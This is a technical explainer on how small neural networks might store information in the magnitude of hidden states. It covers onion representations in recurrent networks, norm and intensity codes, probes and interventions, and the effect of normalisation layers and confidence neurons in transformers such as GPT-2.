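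An onion representation can hold far more than a norm code because it uses the amounts along many directions, while a norm code stores everything in one number. With 30 possible tokens in each of nine positions, there are about 2 × 10¹³ possible sequences, or 44 bits, and 30 directions are enough to store any of them. A tenth position would add 4.9 bits without requiring a new direction.

The drawback is that later items are tiny. The ninth has a size of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. If the network subtracts the first item with a 1% error, the error left over is about as large as the sixth item. Rounding can also erase later items. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding the eighth item, at 0.0016, to an entry of that size would leave the entry unchanged. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their small recurrent networks learned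 such codes easily in bf16. They suggest that redundant entries of the hidden state may act as an ensemble, but they don't know how much the code can hold.

Another limit is that the tokens have to be read in order. A dot product can identify only the largest item left, so to reach the fifth token the network has to find and remove the first four. This suits a network that repeats a sequence from the beginning, one token per step, but as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't suit a model that has to look up items in an arbitrary order. A transformer component that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix once would identify only the first token.

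A linear probe has the same difficulty. In a two-token sequence, the amount of A is 0.4 if A is second, 1 if it is first, and 1.4 if it is in both positions. The probe can detect "A is first" with a threshold between 0.4 and 1. "A is second" corresponds to 0.4 and 1.4 but not to 1, so no single threshold can detect it.

A norm-only probe finds almost nothing, since AB and BA both have a norm of 1.08. Normalisation makes little difference, because it shrinks every item by the same factor. The ratio stays at 1 to 0.4, so AB and BA still point in different directions. Only special cases, such as A and AA, differ in length alone. The "scale" in an onion representation is therefore the size of the vectors the network adds together, and the direction of their sum carries nearly all the information. Experiments that rescale the hidden state, or look only at its norm, can't rule this code out.

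Csordás and colleagues place onion representations outside the linear representation hypothesis. In the toy model, "A is first" and "A is second" can be treated as two features with the vectors e(A) and 0.4 · e(A). These vectors point the same way, so the direction doesn't identify the feature. The 0.4 also doesn't mean a weak A, which breaks Olah's rule that scaling a feature's vector represents its intensity. The toy formula is still a sum of vectors, and in the terms of Garg and colleagues, the model satisfies linear representation but fails linear accessibility.

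Like the norm code, an onion representation is a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis but not the weak form. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative.

### What each probe would detect

| Code | Linear probe on raw vectors | Norm-only probe | Linear probe on normalised vectors | Evidence against the strong form? |
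|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm code | Works if hidden states share a common component | Works | Chance | Yes |
| Intensity code | Works, apart from interference | Near chance, unless the feature dominates the vector | Detects presence, may blur exact strength | No |
| Onion representation | Reads the largest item only | Near chance | About the same as on raw vectors | Yes |

The clearest sign of a norm code is that the norm-only probe succeeds while the probe on normalised hidden states fails. A probe can detect an onion representation only if it subtracts each item before decoding the next.

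Some evidence from language models is harder to place in the table. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked at single entries of the hidden state in models including Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2. In the entries that responded most strongly, texts about different subjects tended to produce values in different ranges. In one entry, the values for technology news clustered in the middle of the entry's range, and those for business themes were towards the upper end. Suppressing an entry only when its value was in the range for one concept did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than suppressing it altogether.

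This resembles an onion representation because different amounts along one axis go with different meanings. But an intensity code would produce much the same pattern. Each entry of a hidden state sums contributions from many features, and texts on different subjects activate different features, so the entry's average value differs between subjects. Haider and colleagues show that the ranges are useful for editing a model, but we can't conclude from the ranges alone that size marks separate items.

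### Sentiment, confidence and decimal digits

Suppose a mildly positive review has a sentiment strength of 1 and an enthusiastic one has a strength of 4. The enthusiastic review's vector extends further in the sentiment direction, which is an intensity code. It would be a norm code if enthusiasm lengthened the whole hidden state without changing its direction. The norm-only probes in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* were near chance on sentiment, but they had to separate positive texts from negative ones, so they could have missed a norm that tracked only the strength of feeling.

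Confidence is a more natural candidate for a norm code. Lengthening the final hidden state multiplies every token's dot product by the same factor, which makes the model more confident without changing which token ranks first. If three tokens have dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 67%. Doubling the length makes the dot products 4, 2 and 0, and the probability rises to 87%.

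A normalisation layer before the output step largely removes differences in the hidden state's length, but *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons that act through this layer. They add vectors that have little direct effect on the output but change how the layer scales the rest of the hidden state. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed that these neurons have no such effect in GPT-2 models without the layer. Each neuron adds an amount along its own direction, as in an intensity code, but its effect on the output resembles that of a norm code.

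Confidence can also be specific to one feature. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues take the nearest position on the curve as the model's estimate, and the length of the hidden state's projection into the six dimensions as its confidence in that estimate. This applies intensity as scaling to a feature with several dimensions. A probe given the norm of the whole hidden state would probably miss this confidence, because those six dimensions contribute only part of the norm.

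Storing digits as a decimal number can fit all three descriptions. Suppose a network stores the sequence 3, 0, 7 as 0.307 · v, where v is a direction. This is an intensity code for the quantity 0.307, which a linear probe can read exactly. It also stores the three digits like an onion representation with γ = 0.1, except that the digits differ in amount instead of direction. A linear probe can't pick out the last digit, because 0.307 and 0.317 both end in 7 but 0.308, which lies between them, does not. If the hidden state contains nothing else, its norm is 0.307, so this is also a norm code. Storing three digits this way takes 1,000 distinguishable lengths, while the 11 levels between 10 and 30 would be enough for only one digit.

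## The small recurrent networks that mark position by magnitude

The onion representation is the only one of these codes that comes with a direct comparison of narrow and wide networks. Csordás and colleagues trained one kind of recurrent network at six widths on the same task. The wide networks stored the token at each position in a separate set of directions, while the narrowest ones seemed to mark position by magnitude. The claim that small models encode information by scale comes from this experiment.

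### The repeat task

The network reads one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a special token that marks the end of the input. It then has to output the same tokens in the same order. A recurrent network can't look back at its input, so any information it keeps about the sequence has to be in its hidden state when the input ends. While repeating the sequence, it receives its previous output as its next input, as a language model does when it generates text, and this feedback matters as much as the width.

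Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU carries one hidden state, whereas the more common LSTM carries two vectors, so a GRU is easier to intervene on. At each step t it computes

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here uₜ is a candidate vector, with every entry between −1 and 1, that the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden state. The gate zₜ has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the hidden state, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each entry of the hidden state takes its new value from uₜ if its gate is 1 and keeps its old value if its gate is 0.

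The researchers trained five networks at each width on a million sequences and tested them on 5,000 sequences outside the training set. The million training sequences included every sequence of one or two tokens and nearly every sequence of three, so almost all the test sequences must have had at least four. A repetition counted as correct only if every token was right. Accuracy was 0.95 at width 48, 0.97 at width 64, and 1.00 at widths 128, 256, 512 and 1024.

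### Looking for a separate subspace for each position

The researchers first guessed that each position has its own subspace, a group of dimensions such as a line or a plane within the space of hidden states. If so, copying one position's subspace from one run into another should change only the token at that position. For example, if the network reads K D M C in one run and B R A T in another, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the second run into the first should make the network output B D A C.

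These subspaces need not line up with individual entries of the hidden state, so the researchers had to search for them. Their method learns a rotation of the hidden state and assigns each rotated dimension to one position or to none. Training adjusts the rotation and the assignment so that the copying produces the right output as often as possible, while the GRU's weights stay fixed.

The method's accuracy was 1.00 at width 1024 and 0.91 at width 512, but it dropped to 0.18 at width 256 and to almost zero below that. The narrower networks still repeated sequences nearly perfectly, so they had to be storing the tokens in some other way.

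Next the researchers tried pairs of neighbouring tokens. After outputting B, a network with feedback can find the stored pair that begins with B and output the other token in that pair. This fails when B occurs twice, because the network then has two pairs beginning with B. About three quarters of random nine-token sequences contain a repeated token, so the networks must also use a mechanism that Csordás and colleagues did not identify.

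To replace one token under this hypothesis, the researchers had to replace both pairs that contain it. This raised accuracy from 0.18 to 0.97 at width 256 and from 0.01 to 0.54 at width 128, but accuracy stayed at 0.01 at widths 48 and 64.

### How closing gates produce decaying sizes

Csordás and colleagues plotted the gates to find out what the smallest networks were doing. At width 1024, each entry's gate stayed open for part of the input and then closed sharply, which froze the entry with a trace of the token that arrived just before the gate closed. Different entries froze at different positions, so each position had its own subspace. At width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together.

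A gradual closing can produce the decaying sizes of an onion representation. Suppose every entry's gate is 1 for the first token, 0.29 for the second and 0.10 for the third. The hidden state after each token is then

h₁ = u₁

h₂ = 0.71 u₁ + 0.29 u₂

h₃ = 0.64 u₁ + 0.26 u₂ + 0.10 u₃

Each token now has about 40% of the weight of the one before it. (In a real GRU the candidate vectors also depend on the previous hidden state, so the weights aren't this clean.)

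The gates have to fall quickly for this to work. If they stayed at 0.6 throughout, the weights would be 0.10, 0.24 and 0.60, and the last token would have the largest. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes a similar recency effect in recurrent networks whose weights shrink the state at every step. Such a state would suit repeating the sequence backwards, but to repeat it forwards the network needs the first token to have the largest weight.

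### Decoding three tokens by hand

Take three possible tokens with perpendicular vectors, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and sizes of 1, 0.4 and 0.16 for the three positions. The sequence C A C has the hidden state

1·C + 0.4·A + 0.16·C = (0.4, 0, 1.16)

1. The largest entry is 1.16, which belongs to C. The network outputs C and subtracts 1·C, leaving (0.4, 0, 0.16).
2. The largest entry is now 0.4, which belongs to A. The network outputs A and subtracts 0.4·A, leaving (0, 0, 0.16).
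3. Only C is left. The network outputs C and subtracts 0.16·C, leaving (0, 0, 0).

The two C's share a direction, but the network still outputs them at the right times because it subtracts only the size that belongs to the current position. It therefore also has to track that size. The toy model of Csordás and colleagues stores it as a separate number, while a GRU has to fit both the tokens and the current size into its hidden state. In all five training runs, the toy model repeated every validation sequence correctly.

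The network also has to subtract the right token. If it outputs B by mistake in step 2 and subtracts 0.4·B, the hidden state becomes (0.4, −0.4, 0.16), and the next output is A, one step late. Csordás and colleagues argue that an onion representation depends on feedback because feedback identifies the token to subtract.

### The onion intervention

If a network uses this code, we can edit a token without finding a subspace for its position. We subtract the old token's vector and add the new token's vector, both scaled to the size for that position. To change the A in C A C into a B, we add 0.4·(B − A) to (0.4, 0, 1.16). This gives (0, 0.4, 1.16), which decodes as C B C.

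In a trained GRU neither the token vectors nor the sizes are known in advance, so Csordás and colleagues learned both. Their intervention adds

sⱼ ⊙ (e(new token) − e(old token))

to the hidden state, where the size for position j is

sⱼ = g ⊙ γʲ + βj + b

The first term shrinks exponentially with position if γ is between 0 and 1, and the rest adds a straight-line trend. Each of the four parameters (g, γ, β and b) has a separate value for each entry of the hidden state, so sⱼ is a vector.

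The table compares all the interventions. As in the repeat task, an output counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right.

| Width | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task, no intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
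| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At widths 48 and 64, only the onion intervention works. In a control with γ and β fixed at 1, the accuracy fell to 21%. The formula then becomes g + b + j, so the size still changes with position, but it grows by the same amount at every step and in every entry. The control shows that the learned pattern of sizes matters, but not how well an intervention would do with no information about position.

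### Reading the sequence with probes

Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the hidden state at the end of the input. At width 64, a linear probe got 1% of sequences right, and a multilayer perceptron, which can learn non-linear patterns, got only 4%. Both had to output all nine positions at once.

The researchers built an onion probe, which reads one token from the hidden state, subtracts it at the learned size and reads the next. It got 97% of sequences right. They also trained new GRUs to decode the same hidden states. A GRU with feedback got 98% right, and one without feedback got 25%. The researchers take this to mean that a decoder without feedback can't read an onion representation. That is a little too strong, since the GRU without feedback did decode some sequences, but the gap is large.

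The same probes show a gradual change with width. At width 128, the linear probe reached 31%, the multilayer perceptron 55% and the GRU without feedback 86%. At width 256, these figures were 89%, 98% and 99%. The networks of width 128 therefore seem to use a code between the onion code and a linear one, which fits the 0.54 for the token-pair intervention.

### Does a narrow network need the onion code?

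Csordás and colleagues explain the pattern by counting the directions each code requires, which they put at 300 for a linear code and 30 for an onion representation. (Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, not 300.) On this account, networks of width 48 and 64 use magnitude because they have too few dimensions for the linear code.

One difficulty is that the onion intervention works at every width. At width 1024 it reached 0.94, although the subspace intervention showed that those networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because the gates close in order in the wide networks too. The onion intervention can't reproduce a sharp closing, but it has a different rate of decay for every entry, and together these rates can approximate one closely enough.

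So the success of the onion intervention does not by itself identify the code. In a more extreme case, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that interventions using flexible non-linear functions to search for a variable succeeded more than 80% of the time in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The onion intervention is much more constrained because it only adds a vector. But the evidence for an onion code at width 64 depends as much on the failure of the subspace interventions there as on the success of the onion one.

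That failure could mean that the search for subspaces doesn't work well in narrow networks. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained another set of GRUs that got no feedback during the repeat phase, only a blank token at each step. The table gives the results for the narrower widths.

| Networks without feedback | 48 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task, no intervention | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
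| Subspace for each token | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each token pair | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Onion intervention | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Onion probe | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The search found token-pair subspaces in these networks at width 64 with an accuracy of 0.95, so its failure in the networks with feedback probably reflects a real difference in how they store the sequence.

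The result also undermines the explanation that small networks mark position by magnitude because they have too few dimensions to do otherwise. A network of width 64 can store the whole sequence in a linear code, and it repeated sequences slightly more accurately with that code (1.00) than networks of the same width did with the onion code (0.97). Training still produced the onion code when feedback was available.

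Counting 270 directions overstates what a linear code needs, because each position holds only one token at a time. At width 64, each of the nine positions could have its own seven dimensions, which can hold more than 100 directions at least 60 degrees apart, so 30 tokens fit easily. At width 48, each position could still have five dimensions, enough for 40 such directions. With unit-length vectors, the stored vector would have a dot product of 1 with the right token's direction and at most 0.5 with any other token's. A real network would need a few more dimensions to track its place in the sequence, which makes width 48 a tight fit.

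The argument from lack of room has its strongest support at width 48. Networks without feedback had an average accuracy of 0.88, which varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.11). Networks with feedback, which seem to use an onion code, averaged 0.95. None of the interventions worked well on the networks without feedback at this width, so it's unclear how they store the sequence.

Width clearly has some effect, since among the networks with feedback, the narrow ones used the onion code and the wide ones used subspaces. But at width 64, removing the feedback was enough to change the code. A plausible explanation is that training settles on whichever code is easiest to learn with the given decoder. With feedback, subtracting the last token is easy, and closing all the gates together may be easier to learn than closing each at its own time. Csordás and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

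The onion probe identifies the code no better than the onion intervention does. It recovered 96% of sequences from the networks of width 64 without feedback, but a linear probe could mostly read those networks too. The onion probe contains a two-layer network and learns a separate set of sizes for each entry, so it can also read codes that do not mark position by magnitude.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives another example, on a different task, of narrow recurrent networks that do not use magnitude. These networks have to output each feature of their input after a fixed delay, and much of the analysis concerns networks of width 2. The hidden state has to keep a feature's age as well as its identity, and the feature's vector changes with each state update. When more features had to fit into the two dimensions, the networks tended to either keep a feature at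 every age up to the delay or drop it completely.

### Magnitude and rotation in a network trained on words

Even at width 64, the onion intervention leaves some doubt about whether magnitude alone marks position. In a pure onion representation, a token's vector has the same direction at every position. But the learned sizes differ between entries, so they can change the vector's direction as well as its length. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 1), the sizes for position 1 are (1, 1), and those for position 3 are (0.2, 0.6). The token contributes (1, 1) at position 1 and (0.2, 0.6) at position 3, which is shorter and turned by about 27 degrees. The intervention can therefore succeed even if direction carries part of the information about position.

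*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the direction changes in a network that repeats English words one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. The network has two LSTMs of width 128, one to read the word and one to output it. Other researchers had trained it on the 30,000 most frequent English words and kept the smallest version that repeated all of them correctly. It also correctly repeats 97% of invented words that sound like English.

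An LSTM carries a hidden state and a second vector called the cell state, so the researchers used both, 256 numbers in total. They measured each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the combined state before the phoneme from the state after it. The length of this difference was largest for the first phoneme and shrank through the word, as expected with an onion representation. In three networks with random weights, the length stayed flat, so the decay comes from training.

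Contrary to the prediction, a phoneme's direction changed with its position. The directions were similar at neighbouring positions, but grew less similar with distance until they were close to perpendicular. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which each phoneme's vector shrinks and turns as the position advances. Suppose a phoneme contributes (1, 0) at the first position, and its vector shrinks to 40% of its length and turns 30 degrees at each step. It then contributes about (0.35, 0.20) at the second position and (0.08, 0.14) at the third. In the network, the 256 entries form 128 pairs, and each pair turns at its own rate.

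The change in direction could also have come from the surrounding phonemes, which differ from word to word. To test whether the network uses this change, the researchers intervened to replace one phoneme in a word and checked whether the network output the edited word. The table gives the accuracy for edits that turned a real word into an invented sequence and vice versa.

| Intervention | Real word to invented | Invented to real word |
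|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each phoneme | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Subspace for each phoneme pair | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Onion | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Spiral | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The two interventions worked about equally well at the first few positions, but from the fourth onwards the onion intervention became much worse, while the spiral one declined slowly. This makes sense if late phonemes are too close in size to tell apart, so that the rotation has to mark their position. The spiral intervention has fewer learned parameters than the onion one, so its advantage doesn't come from greater flexibility. Momeni and colleagues also tested exponential decay without rotation, which reached 0.64. Adding the rotation raised this to 0.72.

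Other comparisons in the same paper favour the spiral less. When both words were real, the onion and spiral interventions both got more than 99% right. When the researchers excluded edits that create sound sequences foreign to English and did not fine-tune the phoneme vectors, the two tied at 0.77. An intervention in which the size changes linearly instead of decaying exponentially did as well as the onion one (0.66 against 0.65). An intervention with few restrictions on how position enters the state reached 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the spiral, so the spiral doesn't capture everything about position either. Most of these figures come from a single run.

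The rotation matters for the claim about small models because it connects the onion code to the linear one. With no rotation, a phoneme's vector keeps its direction and only its length marks the position, as in an onion representation. If the vector turns by 90 degrees into new dimensions at every step, each position has its own directions and the code is linear. The word network falls in between. It has a width of 128, the same width at which the GRUs of Csordás and colleagues were halfway between the two codes, although the tasks and architectures differ. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle per position grows with network size, which they could not check because they studied only one trained network.

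They also looked for the same pattern in recordings from the auditory cortex of epilepsy patients listening to sentences. The change in the brain's response from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in the word, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between size and position. The change shrank in the same way among phonemes that were about equally predictable. The recordings had too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for rotation, and they can't show whether the brain uses the size to keep track of position.

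### No replication in transformers or state-space models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the onion code in a transformer or in a state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent network that some language models use. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs. They expected other gated networks such as LSTMs to learn the code too, and the word network partly supports this. They also saw reason to expect it in transformers and state-space models.

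They trained no language model, which later papers have sometimes overlooked. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, cites their work for experiments with "recurrent networks and reduced-scale LLMs".

State-space models are more likely than transformers to use an onion code. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) explains the difference between the two using string copying. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and can look up any of them, while a state-space model has to compress the string into a state of fixed size, as a GRU does. State-space models perform far worse than transformers on this task.

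Two studies have examined what the state of Mamba, a state-space model, contains. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) trained small Mamba models to memorise key-value pairs and return the value for a given key. Projecting the state onto the vocabulary recovered an approximate table of all the pairs. Items in an onion representation would have to be decoded one at a time, so this looks more like a linear code. The task also requires looking up pairs in any order, which is hard with an onion representation.

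*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) studied Mamba language models on ordinary text. In one example, the prompt mentions the Space Needle and then asks a question about the U.S. state it stands in. At one layer, "Seattle" was the top-ranked word in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the word never appears in the prompt. This is compatible with both an onion code, in which early items are large and stay readable, and a linear code with a separate direction for the city.

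There is less reason to expect transformers to mark position by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues argue that even large language models have a small residual stream compared with the number of features they represent, so they too might have to compress. But the GRUs also had to produce the tokens in a fixed order, received each output as the next input, and could store the sequence only in one hidden state. A transformer also receives its outputs as inputs, but it can look up earlier tokens through attention, so it has little need to pack a sequence into one vector. To mark position by magnitude, it would also have to preserve the different magnitudes through its normalisation layers, which the GRUs did not have.

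## What normalisation layers do to length

A GRU can respond directly to the length of its hidden state. It sets each gate by taking a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and mapping the result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a gate has weights (0.2, 0.1) and a constant of −1, ignoring the current token's contribution. For the hidden state (3, 4), the sum is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, and the gate opens to 0.5. For (6, 8), which has the same direction but twice the length, the sum is 1, and the gate opens to 0.73.

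A transformer component with the same weights would respond identically to (3, 4) and (6, 8), because a normalisation layer first rescales them to the same length. A code that depends on length may therefore work in a GRU but fail in a transformer. Recurrent networks can have normalisation layers too, although the GRUs of Csordás and colleagues did not. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) recommended them in *Layer Normalization*, particularly for recurrent networks, where the size of the inputs to the recurrent units otherwise tends to grow or shrink at every step.

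### Why the length of the input cancels out

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides a vector x by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ²)

Here g is a learned vector with one number for each entry. If we multiply x by a positive constant c, every squared entry grows by a factor of c², so the root mean square grows by a factor of c. The constant then cancels:

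RMSNorm(cx) = g ⊙ cx / (c · RMS(x)) = RMSNorm(x)

For (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, or about 3.54. If both entries of g are 1, the output is (0.85, 1.13). For (6, 8), the root mean square is 7.07 and the output is the same. Since RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d, dividing x by RMS(x) always gives a vector of length √d, or 32 at a width of 1024, before the multiplication by g.

LayerNorm, the older layer, also subtracts the mean:

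LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b, with σ = √((1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²)

In this formula μ is the mean of the entries and b is a second learned vector. Multiplying x by c multiplies μ, the differences from μ, and σ by c, so the constant cancels again. For example, (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3 and a σ of 2.16, which gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) before the learned vectors are applied. Doubling the input to (2, 4, 12) gives the same result. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the possible outputs as lying on an ellipsoid. The rescaling puts every vector on a sphere, g stretches the sphere, and b shifts it.

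LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes one of the d directions. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that this step was unnecessary and that LayerNorm works because its output doesn't depend on the input's length. They tested RMSNorm, which rescales the input without subtracting the mean, in a GRU-based translation model. On one test set, RMSNorm scored 22.4, LayerNorm 22.6 and the model without normalisation 21.7. On another, RMSNorm scored 23.7, LayerNorm 23.6 and the model without normalisation 23.4. Subtracting the mean therefore adds little, which fits their explanation.

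Programs add a small stabilising term to the mean square before taking the root, to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is slightly inexact. For a hidden state with a norm of 20 and a width of 1024, typical of the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the mean square is 400/1024, or 0.39. Adding a common stabilising term of 0.00001 hardly changes the divisor. Doubling the norm then changes the output by about one part in 100,000, which is far below the precision of bf16. The term would start to matter at norms around 0.1.

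If the norm of a hidden state encodes a value, the next component cannot recover that value.

### A longer hidden state turns less

The norm can still affect the layers after that, because most current language models normalise only a copy of the hidden state. In this layout, called Pre-Norm, a component F computes its output from the normalised copy, and the model adds that output to the original:

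hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + F(Norm(hₖ))

Suppose a component's output is (0, 2). If the hidden state was (3, 4), it becomes (3, 6), and its direction turns by about 10 degrees. If it was (6, 8), it becomes (6, 10) and turns by only about 6 degrees. The component's input and output are the same in both cases, but the new hidden states have different directions, so the next normalisation layer no longer makes them identical.

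If we replace hₖ with c·hₖ, the next hidden state is c·hₖ + F, which has the same direction as hₖ + F/c. Doubling the length of the hidden state has the same effect on the new direction as halving F. A very long hidden state therefore keeps nearly the same direction through the remaining layers, as if the model had skipped them, while the direction of a very short one soon depends mostly on what the later layers add.

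A transformer could recover a value from the norm by adding a fixed vector, which changes the direction of a short hidden state more than that of a long one. Suppose the hidden state is either (5, 0) or (10, 0), and a component adds (0, 2). The results, (5, 2) and (10, 2), are 22 and 11 degrees from the first axis, and a later component can tell these directions apart with a dot product. A transformer can therefore encode information in the norm, but one component has to convert it to a direction before another can use it. No component can do this after the last addition, so doubling the final hidden state leaves the prediction unchanged.

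### Normalisation preserves ratios

Normalisation erases a norm code from the copy of the hidden state that a component receives, but it preserves an onion code because it doesn't change the ratios between items. RMSNorm turns the hidden state for C A C in the decoding example, (0.4, 0, 1.16), into about (0.56, 0, 1.64). The amount of C is 2.9 times the amount of A in both.

Decoding an onion code is harder after normalisation, because the size of each item's contribution then depends on the other items. With C A C, the first token contributes 1.41 times the vector for C to the normalised copy. With C A B, it contributes 1.59 times that vector, because the total is shorter and is therefore divided by a smaller number. The difference of 0.18 is nearly as large as the third token's contribution, about 0.23 or 0.25. If a decoder subtracted a fixed amount of C from the normalised copy, the error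 could hide the third token.

A transformer could avoid this problem by subtracting from the original hidden state. One component would find the largest item in the normalised copy and output its vector with a minus sign. Adding that output to (0.4, 0, 1.16) leaves (0.4, 0, 0.16), where the next component would find A. Decoding an onion code this way would take at least one component for each token. The transformer would also have to control the length of its hidden states, even though normalisation preserves the ratios. If earlier layers had doubled the original hidden state to (0.8, 0, 2.32), the same subtraction would leave (0.8, 0, 1.32), and the next component would find C again.

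### Neurons that lower confidence by adding length

The neurons that regulate confidence through the normalisation layer add a long vector in a direction that the output step ignores, which weakens everything the output step does respond to. Earlier researchers had found these neurons in GPT-2, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* was the first paper to explain how they work.

A neuron here is one entry in the inner layer of a multilayer perceptron. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. The confidence neurons are in the last layer. Their output vectors are unusually long, even though training penalises large weights, yet they barely change the relative scores of the tokens. GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, has about a dozen directions that the output matrix maps close to zero, and the confidence neurons write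 almost entirely into those directions.

Suppose the final hidden state has length 20 and gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0, which give the first a probability of 67%. A confidence neuron then adds a vector of length 15 in an ignored direction at right angles to the hidden state. The hidden state's length rises to √(20² + 15²) = 25, so the normalisation layer divides by a number 1.25 times as large. The scores become 1.6, 0.8 and 0, so the ranking stays the same but the first token's probability falls to 61%.

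The researchers tested this with ablation, replacing a neuron's activation with its average value. They measured how much this changed the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Then they repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation divisor at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect on loss.

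One of these neurons strongly affects GPT-2 Small's predictions on repeated text. The researchers gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated once, and it predicted the second copy with high confidence. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average over the first copy, the entropy of the predictions (how widely they spread probability over the tokens) fell by up to 70%. For short repeated phrases in ordinary text, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron seems to protect against confident mistakes. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is wrong. In one example, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss.

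These neurons are the clearest case of a transformer using length. But the final prediction depends on the size of the ignored part of the hidden state relative to the rest. In the example above, the neuron turns the hidden state by 37 degrees towards an ignored direction. Doubling the entire hidden state afterwards would not change the model's confidence. The neuron changes the norm, but a probe could read its contribution from the direction alone.

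The mechanism's strength has no obvious relation to model size. Normalisation accounts for around 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Gemma 2B. The researchers suggest that architecture and training settings explain the variation. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M and found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the output matrix respond less to its weakest directions.

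The neurons also take up room, since GPT-2 Small devotes about a dozen of its 768 dimensions (1.6%) to directions that its output step ignores. If small models were severely short of dimensions, we would expect training to put these to other uses. A severe shortage therefore seems less likely, although better confidence may be useful enough to justify giving up these dimensions even in a shortage.

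### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested how much a finished model's performance depends on normalisation by removing it from the four GPT-2 models, which range from Small (124 million parameters) to XL (1.5 billion).

The researchers replaced σ, which LayerNorm computes separately for each token, with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. They kept the subtraction of the mean and the learned vectors, so the layer became a linear function. In the altered models, (6, 8) gives a component twice the input that (3, 4) does, apart from the constant b.

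Replacing all the normalisation layers at once broke the models beyond repair, so the researchers replaced one at a time and trained the model a little further after each replacement. They started with the layers before the perceptrons, then replaced those before attention, and finally the one before the output step. They also penalised differences in σ between tokens at that last layer, which pushed the final hidden states towards equal lengths.

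The table shows how much higher the loss was without LayerNorm than for the original model or a copy given the same amount of further training with LayerNorm in place, whichever did better. The further training used OpenWebText. The Pile is a different collection, from which the researchers filtered out texts with characters that OpenWebText lacks.

| Model | Width | Increase in loss, OpenWebText | Increase in loss, filtered Pile |
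|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1024 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1280 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1600 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 in loss means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 2.5%, and an increase of 0.096 means it falls by about 9%. More training did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to make a small but lasting contribution.

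On OpenWebText, the increase was largest for the smallest model, and on the filtered Pile it was smallest for the largest model, but neither column shows a steady trend. The training settings also differed between models, and a model may lose performance without LayerNorm for reasons unrelated to storing information in length. These numbers therefore don't show that small models rely on length more.

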